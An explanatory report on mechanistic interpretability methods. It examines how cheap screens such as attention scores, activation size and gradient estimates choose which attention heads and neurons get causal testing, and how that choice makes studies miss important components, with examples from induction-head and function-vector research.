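# How the choice of candidates shapes which mechanisms interpretability research finds

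## Why do researchers choose candidates before testing causes?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, including which internal parts take part in a behaviour and what each of them contributes. The field exists because nobody designs those parts by hand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. So researchers take the trained network apart, and a typical study ends with a short list of parts (a few attention heads, some neurons) that supposedly produce the behaviour.

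A component is any part of the network that a researcher can change on its own. To find out whether a component matters for a behaviour, researchers change it and see whether the behaviour changes. But a large model has millions or billions of components, and each test requires running the model. Researchers therefore often start with a screen, which ranks all the components by a measure that takes less compute. They run the causal test only on the top-ranked components, called candidates, and publish those that turn out to matter. Components that the screen ranks too low are never causally tested, so the choice of screen partly determines which mechanism a study can find, and this report examines how much.

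### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to it:

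stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Apart from a normalisation step, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and the updates that the components add to it. This makes it reasonable to study one component at a time. However, later components compute their updates from the sum so far, so a change in an early layer also affects later layers.

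Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors derived from the residual stream. It takes the dot product of a position's query with the key at each position available to it, and the softmax function turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, projected back to the width of the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine how much each position contributes to the output, while the values carry the information that is moved.

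Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks process each position separately. Each neuron in the block takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, scales a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. After the last layer, another matrix turns the final vector into logits, which are the model's scores for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

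Learned features are another kind of component. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Features tend to be easier to understand than neurons, but there are very many of them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of practical methods, gives a typical size of 16 to 128 features for every dimension of the model.

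### Testing one component

The oldest causal test is ablation, in which the researcher sets a component's contribution to zero or to its average and measures how much the behaviour degrades. The choice between zero and average can change the measured effect considerably. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, studied how AION-1, a transformer trained on sky surveys, predicts a galaxy's redshift (a stand-in for its distance). Zeroing one attention head lowered R², the share of the variation in redshift that the predictions explain, by 0.052. Replacing the same head's output with its average lowered R² by 0.099, almost twice as much.

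Activation patching replaces the component's activation with the value it takes on a different, contrasting input. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a paper from Google DeepMind, use a pair of prompts that makes a good illustration. The first gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, so the right next token is "Spain". The second is identical except that the city is Beijing and the answer "China". One patch goes like this (the probabilities are invented):

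1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt and record the loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability of "Spain". Suppose that probability is 90%. Then L is 0.105.
3. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component, n, with the stored Beijing value, and let everything after n recompute. Suppose "Spain" falls to 30%. Now L is 1.204.
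4. Subtract. The effect of n is 1.204 − 0.105, or about 1.10.

In general:

I(n) = L(model with n replaced) − L(model)

An effect of zero means the swap made no difference. Kramár and colleagues average I(n) over all the prompt pairs in a dataset and take the absolute value as the component's contribution. Barez and colleagues use a performance score instead of a loss and reverse the subtraction, so a positive number still means the patch worsened performance. Some researchers also run the test in reverse, putting the Barcelona activation into the Beijing run to see whether one component is enough to restore "Spain".

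The result of this test depends heavily on how the two prompts differ. Both ask for a country in the same format, so a component that only tracks the format has much the same activation in both runs, and patching it changes almost nothing. Ablating that component might still ruin the answer. Whether a component matters therefore depends on the test and the inputs, and a screen can only be right or wrong relative to a particular test on particular inputs.

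### What a full sweep costs

Testing each component takes a separate forward pass (one complete run of the model) for every prompt pair. Models often have few enough attention heads to test every one. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ablated every head, one at a time, in five language models with 128 to 1,152 heads each to find which heads copy a domain name or an IP address out of a prompt.

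Testing every neuron in a large language model takes a lot of computation. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. The count treats each neuron at each token position as a separate component, which is necessary for learning where in the prompt something happens. At a thousand forward passes a second, an optimistic rate for a model of that size, testing every component would take a month for one prompt pair and ten years for the 120 pairs in one of the paper's test sets. Treating all positions of a neuron as one component reduces the number to about 2.6 million passes per pair, which is still a lot for one behaviour.

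Researchers tend to test every attention head but screen neurons first. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this division explicit in *Weight Patching*. Their test copies a component's weights from an instruction-tuned model into the base model it came from, and measures how much of the internal signature of instruction-following this restores. They run the exact test wherever covering every component is feasible, chiefly on heads. They call exhaustive testing of neurons computationally prohibitive, so they screen neurons with a gradient-based score.

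But researchers screen small sets of candidates too. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks the 384 heads of Pythia-410M, a small language model, by a contrast score that takes little compute, then intervenes individually on only the top 192. Halving the number of interventions saves compute when each one runs over a whole dataset, but 384 heads are few enough to test them all, so saving compute alone doesn't explain every screen in the literature.

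### Screen, then verify

Kramár and colleagues describe the usual two-stage routine. Researchers first compute a quick estimate of every component's effect. They then patch the components one by one, starting with the largest estimate, and discard those whose true effect is small. Kramár and colleagues call this second stage verification. Their own screen, attribution patching, scores every component at once with two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. Verifying the top thousand neurons then takes about a thousand further passes instead of 2.7 billion.

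Four kinds of screen are in common use:

- Attention pattern. Rank heads by how much attention weight they place on tokens that look relevant. Researchers have looked for "safety heads" this way, by adding up the attention on refusal-related tokens.
- Activation size. Rank neurons or features by how strongly, or how often, they activate on the inputs of interest. One study found "reasoning features" by scoring activity around words such as "Wait" and "Therefore".
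- Probe accuracy. Train a probe, a small classifier, to read some property from each component's activations, and rank the components by how well it does.
- Gradient estimate. Use the derivative of the output with respect to each component to predict what patching it would do. Attribution patching belongs here.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues counts attention weights as a kind of magnitude, and it rates magnitude as needing few resources but giving only correlational evidence. It rates gradients as moderate evidence and probes as weak evidence, with both needing a moderate amount of resources. It recommends following up on all of these methods with interventions, which it rates as strong evidence but resource-intensive.

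Researchers still choose candidates first, even though computing power is less scarce than it once was. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, built an AI system that does interpretability research largely on its own, with a library of 32 methods in eleven families. According to the library's entry on causal attribution, exact tests can take a lot of computation, and researchers often narrow down the components first by magnitude or gradient. The entries also include warnings that a large magnitude does not show that a component is necessary, that a property a probe can decode may not be causally important, and that gradient rankings can miss effects that later computation cancels or amplifies. The first two warnings are about components that a screen wrongly includes, and only the third is about components it leaves out.

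To find the heads that Pythia-1B uses to track another person's beliefs, the system ranked the model's heads by Fisher information, a measure built from squared gradients, and then ablated the highest-ranked ones. Zeroing one of these heads cut accuracy on questions about another person's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while ablating random heads changed little. This is good evidence that the chosen head is special, but only weak evidence that no others are, because a random draw will rarely include the one or two heads that the ranking misjudged.

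Automation can also embed the screen more deeply in the search. *MechRL* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that looks for circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a behaviour. The agent "never searches the full computation graph". It chooses only among the K connections ranked highest by a gradient score, so it cannot select a connection outside that set, even if it gets better at choosing.

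### What verification cannot catch

A screen can let through a component that does nothing (a false positive) or rank an important component too low for anyone to test it (a false negative). Researchers can rule out a false positive by patching the component and seeing no effect, so Kramár and colleagues don't regard false positives as much of a problem. They point out that false negatives are hard to remedy without verifying every component, which the screen was meant to avoid.

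Suppose a network has 10,000 components, 40 of which matter for some behaviour. The screen passes 100 components, including 28 of the 40. The researcher tests all 100, discards 72, and publishes the 28 that matter. The experiments are sound, and another laboratory that repeats them will confirm each result. Recall, the share of the important components that the procedure found, is 28 out of 40, or 70%. But the researcher can't calculate recall from the data, because the tests don't show how many important components the screen missed. The same 100 tests could have given exactly the same results if the network had only 28 important components, or if it had 400.

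The researcher is unlikely to find the missing 12 by testing a few more components at random. They are among 9,900 untested components, so another 100 random tests have only about an 11% chance of finding even one. The measured effects may fade towards the bottom of the candidate list, but this suggests that the remainder is negligible only if the screen's ranking tracks the true effects throughout. A component that the screen has badly misjudged could rank 101st or 9,000th.

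Zhang and colleagues chose their candidates carefully in the astronomy study. AION-1 has 144 attention heads in twelve blocks. They had already ablated the twelve heads in the first block and found one with a large effect, and they wanted to know whether any later head had an effect as large. Instead of running 132 more ablations over the test set, they computed a gradient score for every head. They first checked the scores against the known effects in the first block, and the two rankings agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.958). The score then flagged five later heads. When they ablated these heads, four had effects above the threshold and one had an effect slightly below it. All five effects were at most about a tenth the size of the large effect in the first block. They concluded that the screen found no comparable head outside that block.

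That is probably right. The paper set its threshold on the dustiest fifth of the galaxies, where ablating the big head lowers R² by roughly 0.1. A head that strong would fall below the 0.0083 threshold only if its gradient score were less than a tenth of its true effect. The score was much more accurate for the big head itself. Over the full test set, it predicted a drop in R² of 0.056, and the measured drop was 0.052. But only five of the 132 later heads were ablated. For the other 127, the conclusion depends on the score, which was checked on only twelve heads, all in the first block of the network.

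Losses also compound when one screen follows another. If the first screen has a recall of 0.8 and the second a recall of 0.7, and their misses are independent, then 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the important components pass both, or about 22 out of 40. If the misses are not independent, the share can range from 50%, when the screens never miss the same component, to 70%, when the second would miss everything the first misses.

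Chains like this are common, even after a full sweep. Kadir and colleagues ablated every head, then patched only the top 50. They kept up to 20 heads whose removal hurt the retrieval task more than three control tasks, and used a probe to discard heads that responded only to networking vocabulary. This left between one and nine heads per model. Some of this narrowing is deliberate, because a head that serves retrieval and arithmetic equally well is a poor choice for a retrieval detector. Such a head may still be a cause of retrieval, so the final list may leave out heads that matter. As a cross-check, they also used a second search algorithm that removes heads in groups, so it can find a head whose importance shows only once others are gone. But it searches only the top 30 heads from the original ablation ranking, so it can't find a head ranked 31st.

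## What is missed when attention heads are chosen by where they attend?

Attention weights are among the easiest things to measure about a head. The model computes them on every forward pass, and plots of them are often easy to interpret. For example, one head may attend to the previous word and another to an earlier mention of the same name. With a handful of forward passes, a researcher can rank every head in the model by how much weight it puts on the tokens that look relevant.

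What a head writes to the residual stream, and how large that write is, depends on the values as well as the attention weights. An attention screen ignores the values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that head A puts 90% of its attention on the token "lamp" and head B puts only 20% there. If full attention to that token would raise the logit for "lamp" by 0.1 for head A and by 3 for head B, then A adds 0.09 and B adds 0.6. The screen ranks A far above B, although B contributes almost seven times as much. The size of the write doesn't determine its effect on the model's output either, since later layers may amplify it, cancel it or make no use of it.

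Heads with similar attention patterns can write different things. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, Anthropic, 2022) scored heads on where they attend and on copying, meaning whether they raise the logit of the token they attend to. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that repeats text word for word scored 0.75 for its attention pattern and 0.89 for copying. Another head, which helps with translation, scored 0.85 for its attention pattern but only 0.20 for copying. Some heads in the larger models had strong attention patterns but negative copying scores, which means they mainly raised the logits of other tokens.

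### The induction score

This attention pattern belongs to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, an induction head at the second "Mr" attends to the token that followed the first one and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley". In general, after A B ... A, the head makes B more likely.

To find such heads, researchers run the model on random tokens and then repeat the sequence:

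fig lamp nine rope fig lamp nine rope

At the second "fig", an induction head attends to the first "lamp". At the second "lamp", it attends to the first "nine", and so on. The induction score is the average attention weight on these tokens:

induction score = average over i of (weight from the second copy of token i to the first copy of token i + 1)

A score of 0.8 means that, on average, 80% of the head's attention goes to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) averages the score over 1,000 sequences, each made of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. Other researchers repeat the sequence four times and call the same measure a prefix-matching score.

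Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by both prefix matching and copying, but later researchers often rank heads by prefix matching alone. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, defend this choice by arguing that many less relevant heads also copy, though they acknowledge that the prefix-matching score is only a proxy for a true induction head.

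A sequence of random tokens has no meaning or grammar that a head could use, so a high score must come from the repetition itself. But a head that matches words by meaning, or that becomes active only when the prompt contains a task, may score low. Formatting can also affect scores. Olsson and colleagues put a start-of-text marker before the random tokens in their prefix-matching test, and they report that without it, some heads that do match prefixes in real text would get anomalously low scores.

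### From induction heads to function vector heads

Researchers first used the prefix-matching score to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this advantage jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), and heads with high scores appeared at the same time. The pattern held across dozens of models.

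"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" ablated every head in its small models, which had one to six layers, without first selecting heads by where they attend. In the small models without MLP blocks, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. But the ablations also revealed a head in a six-layer model that was not an induction head, and removing it had an effect similar to reversing the early jump in training. A researcher who ablated only the heads with high prefix-matching scores would have missed it.

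They did not run ablations on their larger models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They estimated that the computation needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so the largest model would need about 10,000 times as much as the smallest. They called their evidence for large models correlational. They also said that other kinds of heads might form during the same jump, and that in large models these could together matter more than induction heads.

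Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from the causal test instead. They worked with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, and gave it few-shot prompts. These contain several worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word for the model to complete. They tested each head as follows:

1. Run the model on correct prompts with ten examples each, and average the head's output at the last token.
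2. Run the model on a prompt with the example answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. Record the probability of the right answer.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace this one head's output with the average from step 1. The head's effect is the increase in the probability of the right answer.

This is activation patching in the restoring direction, averaged over 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each. Testing the whole model takes about 200,000 patched runs, many more than an attention score needs but still feasible.

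"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" found that the largest effect of any single head was only about five percentage points. But summing the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects produced a vector that represents the task, which the paper calls a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream while GPT-J processed prompts with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Researchers now call the heads that produce such vectors function vector heads.

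Todd and colleagues then computed the prefix-matching score of every head. Only three of the top ten had high scores (0.56, 0.49 and 0.31), so if they had screened for high scores, they would have missed the other seven. Some other heads had high scores but little causal effect.

The top heads did have a recognisable attention pattern on few-shot prompts, where they attended mostly to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would. But several of them didn't show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens. So at least some of the misses came from the choice of test input, not from a limit on what attention weights can show.

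### Removing induction heads but keeping function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt ranked attention heads by induction score and by the causal score of Todd and colleagues in twelve language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 45 tasks. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by each score had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%.

An overlap of zero is less informative for the smaller models. The smallest has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, and three others have at most three heads in each group. The models with 1,024 heads have about 20 in each group, so their small overlap is more informative.

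Even so, the two scores are correlated. In most models, the function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score. In a model with 1,024 heads, they would rank roughly 50th to 100th, so testing only the top 20 would miss most of them, but testing the top 100 would probably find many. Many of the false negatives therefore result from where the cutoff is set.

The correlation also makes ablation results hard to interpret, because removing the top induction heads can remove function vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt first ablated heads without correcting for this, replacing each head's output with its average. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function vector heads. From this alone, they might have concluded that both kinds of heads matter.

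They then repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score, and when they removed function vector heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads that were not induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. They concluded that the earlier damage from removing induction heads came mostly from heads in both groups.

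This is a reasonable conclusion, but excluding the shared heads can't show which of their two functions makes them important. The experiment shows that heads with only the induction pattern matter little, and that heads can matter without a strong induction pattern. A shared head might still matter partly because of induction.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which later fell. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. Choosing heads by where they attend would therefore have selected some future function vector heads at an early checkpoint but missed them in the finished model.

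They suggest two explanations. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that disappears from these heads once a better one develops. Or the heads may keep doing induction and gain other functions, which would spread their attention over more tokens and lower the score. They consider the second explanation harder to reconcile with their ablations, because removing function vector heads with little induction behaviour still had a large effect.

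### How much of the disagreement is due to the screen?

The change from an attention screen to a causal test explains only part of why the studies picked out different heads, because they also measured different behaviours. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at two positions in ordinary text, a measure Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. Much of the benefit of a longer text comes from recurring names and phrases, which induction heads are well suited to predicting. Few-shot accuracy depends on working out a task from examples. For many tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, the right answer appears nowhere in the prompt, so copying an earlier token can't produce it.

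Yin and Steinhardt evaluated their ablations on both measures. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. The prefix-matching score was thus fairly good at finding heads that matter for the behaviour Olsson and colleagues measured. It did much worse when later researchers applied it to few-shot learning, which is also called in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason for the disagreement.

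The token-loss difference is also an imperfect measure of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the heads that were not induction heads increased it. They suggest that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or the earlier text, so when an ablation damages the general knowledge, the earlier text contributes more and the measured in-context learning goes up.

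The difference between the two kinds of heads also depends on model size. Removing induction heads and removing function vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, but the effects diverged as models got larger. The causal evidence from Olsson and colleagues came from small models, so both studies may be right about the models they ablated.

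A more serious concern is that the comparison favours function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for their causal effect on few-shot prompts, while the induction score uses no such prompts. They then judged both groups by how much removing the heads reduced few-shot accuracy. To reduce the function vector heads' advantage, they randomly split the 37 tasks they took from Todd and colleagues, using 26 to score the heads and 11 for the ablations. They also added eight new tasks to the ablations, for a total of 19 evaluation tasks. A head that helped only with the 26 scoring tasks would therefore have no advantage in the comparison.

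This rules out the crudest form of the problem, but the evaluation tasks still have the same format of ten examples and a query, and four of the new ones are variations on the old. Helping with this kind of prompt in general is enough to give a head a high causal score. The causal score is still the better screen, because it was better at finding the heads that matter. The shared format matters more for the claim that function vectors, and not induction, drive few-shot learning. A fairer comparison would also rank heads by a causal test of induction, such as how much accuracy falls when the researcher blocks only the induction attention pattern.

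### The evidence for induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova came close to such a test. They selected the top 1% and 3% of heads by prefix-matching score in two models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one experiment they ablated these heads completely. In another they kept the heads but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. If the heads matter because of this induction pattern, blocking it should do about as much damage as removing the heads.

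The tasks involved abstract patterns with meaningless labels. In the repetition task, for example, the model has to label sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar". In a word-pair task, it has to distinguish a fruit followed by an animal from a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Guessing gives about 50%. With ten examples in the prompt, the accuracies were:

| Model and task | Full model | Top 3% of heads ablated | Pattern blocked in those heads | Random 3% ablated |
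|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern accounted for most of the damage on repetition and a little over half on word pairs. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern did more damage than removing the heads. The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, so depth doesn't explain the difference. Ablating the heads also reduced performance on ordinary language tasks. On a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B eliminated 63.8% of the benefit of having examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

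These effects are large, and they show that the heads matter because of what they attend to. But the blocked tokens include the labels of the earlier examples, which the function vector heads of Todd and colleagues attend to most. Blocking them would disable a function vector head as well as an induction head. Crosbie and Shutova also didn't exclude function vector heads from the group they ablated. Their results are therefore compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that the damage comes mostly from heads that are both induction heads and function vector heads.

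The tasks may also explain part of the difference. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" appear many times in the prompt, so a model can do well by finding a similar example and copying its label. Induction probably helps more with this kind of task than with naming opposites or capital cities.

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied a much larger model, OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They ranked the heads by importance for 14 language tasks and removed them in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy changed little until they had removed about 70%. The remaining heads kept most of the total prefix-matching score after 20% of the heads were removed, and the total fell sharply only after 40%, so prefix matching is concentrated in the important heads. The total copying score fell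 steadily from the beginning, so even unimportant heads do some copying.

They estimated the importance ranking from gradients because they considered it infeasible to ablate 4,608 heads one at a time. The removal experiment confirms that the lowest-ranked heads matter little as a group. It is weaker evidence for the order of the heads near the top, where researchers would choose candidates.

Their result also concerns false positives more than false negatives. If heads with high prefix-matching scores are rarely unimportant, the screen will select few useless heads, but it may still miss many important ones. Bansal and colleagues say that heads other than induction heads are also capable of the more sophisticated behaviour. The same limitation applies to Crosbie and Shutova, who began with the highest-scoring heads and note that their experiments can't show whether other mechanisms contribute.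 Both studies are good evidence that the screen selects heads that matter, but neither measures what share of the important heads it finds.

### Using attention after the causal test

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared attention and causal scores in a larger and newer model, Llama3-70B. The model had to infer whether sequences of arbitrary tokens followed the pattern ABA or ABB, and complete the last one. They wanted to find heads that carry the abstract pattern instead of the tokens themselves, so they patched between pairs of prompts like these (shortened here to one example each):

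- "fig lamp fig, nine rope" follows ABA, so the next token is "nine".
- "lamp fig fig, rope nine" follows ABB, so the next token is also "nine".

If a head carries only the answer "nine", copying its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt leaves the answer unchanged. But if it carries the instruction to repeat the second item, the answer should change from "nine" to "rope". Yang and colleagues scored every head by how far patching it at the last position pushed the model towards this new answer.

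These causal scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, but 0.82 with the function vector score. A screen based on random repeated tokens would have been close to useless for ranking heads on this task. The comparison is again somewhat uneven, because the function vector score is also a causal measure computed on the same ABA and ABB tasks. A correlation over all heads also depends heavily on the many that do very little, so it doesn't give the recall for the top heads.

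The heads they chose by causal effect had informative attention patterns. The top ten attended from the end of the prompt to the last item of each example, where a head would need to attend to get information about which position the pattern repeats. Todd and colleagues had found much the same in GPT-J. This suggests that a better attention screen for few-shot tasks would rank heads by how much they attend to the example answers on the actual prompts. But both teams examined this pattern only in heads they had already selected by a causal test, so their results don't show how many other heads attend to the same tokens and contribute nothing, or how many candidates a researcher would have to test to find most of the heads that matter.

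## What is missed when neurons are chosen by activation size or direct effect on the output?

Most models have too many neurons to ablate one at a time, so neuron studies usually start with a screen. The screens that need the least compute use the neurons' activations, which the model computes on every forward pass anyway. Another common screen estimates how much each neuron adds directly to the logit of the right answer. Both leave the model unchanged, so they can't show how it would behave without the neuron.

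### The common scores

A neuron adds its activation, a, times a fixed output vector, w, to the residual stream. Most of the common scores use only the activation:

- Activation frequency. The share of inputs, or of token positions, on which a is above a threshold, usually zero.
- Mean activation magnitude. The average size of a, ignoring its sign.
- Activation entropy. This name covers two different scores. The on/off version is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the activation frequency, and it is highest for neurons that are active on half the inputs. The class version measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over classes of input, such as emotions, and researchers pick the neurons with the lowest values.
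- Contrast between classes. The frequency in the class where the neuron is most often active, minus the frequency in the runner-up class. A neuron that is active 60% of the time on angry speech and 20% of the time on sad or happy speech has a contrast of 0.4.
- Direct output effect. This is a × (w · u), where u is the row of the output matrix that produces the logit of the token of interest. It gives the amount that the neuron adds straight to that logit, leaving out its influence through later layers.

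Suppose a model gives "Spain" a logit of 5 and "France" a logit of 4, and that three of its neurons behave as follows (all the numbers are invented, and the example ignores normalisation):

| Neuron | Activation | Length of output vector | What it writes | Direct output effect on "Spain" | Fall in "Spain" logit when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 8 units in a direction that no later component uses | 0 | 0 |
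| B | 0.5 | 4 | 2 units in the direction that raises "Spain" | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 unit in a direction that makes a later neuron raise "Spain" by 3 | 0 | 3 |

Ranking by activation size puts neuron A far above neurons B and C. Yet ablating A changes nothing, while ablating either B or C makes the model answer "France". Ranking by direct effect on the output puts B first but scores C the same as A, because C acts entirely through a later layer.

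*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector, because activation alone doesn't indicate how much the neuron changes the residual stream. In the example, A scores 8, B scores 2 and C scores 1. A still ranks first because the score measures how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, not whether later parts of the model use it.

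The largest activations may also have little to do with the task. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions of the residual stream, at a few token positions, and can be almost the same whatever the input. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values caused a single direction to account for 70–99.9% of the variation in the residual stream. Neurons that help produce these values will probably rank high by magnitude for any task. They may be important to the model in general without being part of the mechanism for a particular behaviour.

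### Ablating the top 1% under each score

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, compared several of these scores on two models that take both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The tasks were answering a question about an image, transcribing text in an image, writing a caption, and finding the right caption among 50. They ranked the neurons by each score, using 7,000 images, then ablated the top 1% of each ranking and measured performance on 3,000 other images.

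They also tested their own method, HONES, which scores neurons in four steps:

1. Replace each attention head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and measure how far performance falls. Keep the heads with the largest falls (30 in LLaVA and 25 in Qwen).
2. Compute every neuron's direct output effect on the right answer.
3. Disable each of the chosen heads in turn, and compute the neurons' direct effects again.
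4. Score each neuron by the average fall in its direct effect, giving more weight to the more important heads. If the direct effect rises, count the change as zero.

HONES therefore favours neurons that push towards the right answer and depend on the important heads to do so. The average scores over the four tasks were:

| Neurons ablated | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.572 | 0.626 |
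| Random 1% | 0.568 | 0.616 |
| Highest on/off entropy | 0.564 | 0.629 |
| Highest frequency | 0.535 | 0.592 |
| Highest magnitude | 0.532 | 0.556 |
| Highest HONES score | 0.477 | 0.503 |

In LLaVA, ablating the neurons with the largest activations lowered the average by 0.040, almost nine times as much as ablating random neurons. But ablating the neurons chosen by HONES lowered it by 0.096, so ranking by activation size missed many neurons that matter.

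In Qwen, ablating the neurons with the highest on/off entropy did less damage than ablating random ones, and average performance rose slightly. Captioning got worse, but question answering and transcription improved. This isn't very surprising, because entropy is highest for neurons active on about half the inputs, regardless of what those neurons do.

For the frequency score, Wang, Hu and Jiang count a neuron as active on an input if its activation is positive at any token position. Because an input contains many tokens, many neurons are probably active on close to 100% of inputs, which makes them hard to rank by frequency.

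The transcription results need some caution because, for each of the three activation rankings, the paper reports the same percentage change in both models (falls of 10.40% and 15.50%, and a gain of 1.87%), which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. With that task excluded, the frequency ranking does slightly more damage than the magnitude ranking in LLaVA. But HONES still does the most damage in both models, and the entropy ranking still does less than random choice in Qwen.

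Wang, Hu and Jiang tested direct output effect only on question answering. Ablating the top 1% of neurons by this score lowered accuracy by 7.4% in LLaVA and 9.8% in Qwen, compared with 27.3% and 36.5% for HONES. Selecting by magnitude lowered it by 6.8% and 22.1%. Without its attention-head step, HONES lowered accuracy by only 10.2% and 11.0%, so most of HONES's advantage came from that step. One possible reason is that a neuron can have a large direct effect without carrying information about the image, for example if it always pushes the output towards a common answer such as "yes".

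The people who ran the comparison also developed HONES, which is itself a screen. Disabling a head can't change the activation of a neuron in an earlier layer, so neurons that come before all of the chosen heads score zero. A neuron like C in the example would also score zero, because HONES counts only direct effects on the answer. The comparison shows that activation scores miss a lot, but it doesn't show how much HONES misses, because nobody tested every neuron individually.

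### Contrast scores and emotion

Contrast scores avoid one problem with magnitude, because a neuron that is equally active on every class gets a low score even if its activation is strong. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) compared contrast with three other scores in models that listened to speech recordings and chose the emotion from a list.

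For each emotion, the researchers measured how often every neuron was active on recordings that the model had classified correctly. They then ablated the top 0.5% of neurons under each score and measured the change in accuracy on that emotion and on the others. Besides frequency, class entropy and contrast, they tested mean deviation, which is the difference between a neuron's frequency for one emotion and its average frequency over all emotions. The table gives the change in percentage points, first for the emotion used to choose the neurons and then for the other emotions:

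| Score | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Class entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Mean deviation | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Contrast | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

Ablating random neurons changed accuracy by at most about half a point. Selecting by mean deviation or contrast therefore found neurons that matter for one emotion and have little effect on the others, while selecting by frequency or class entropy mostly did not.

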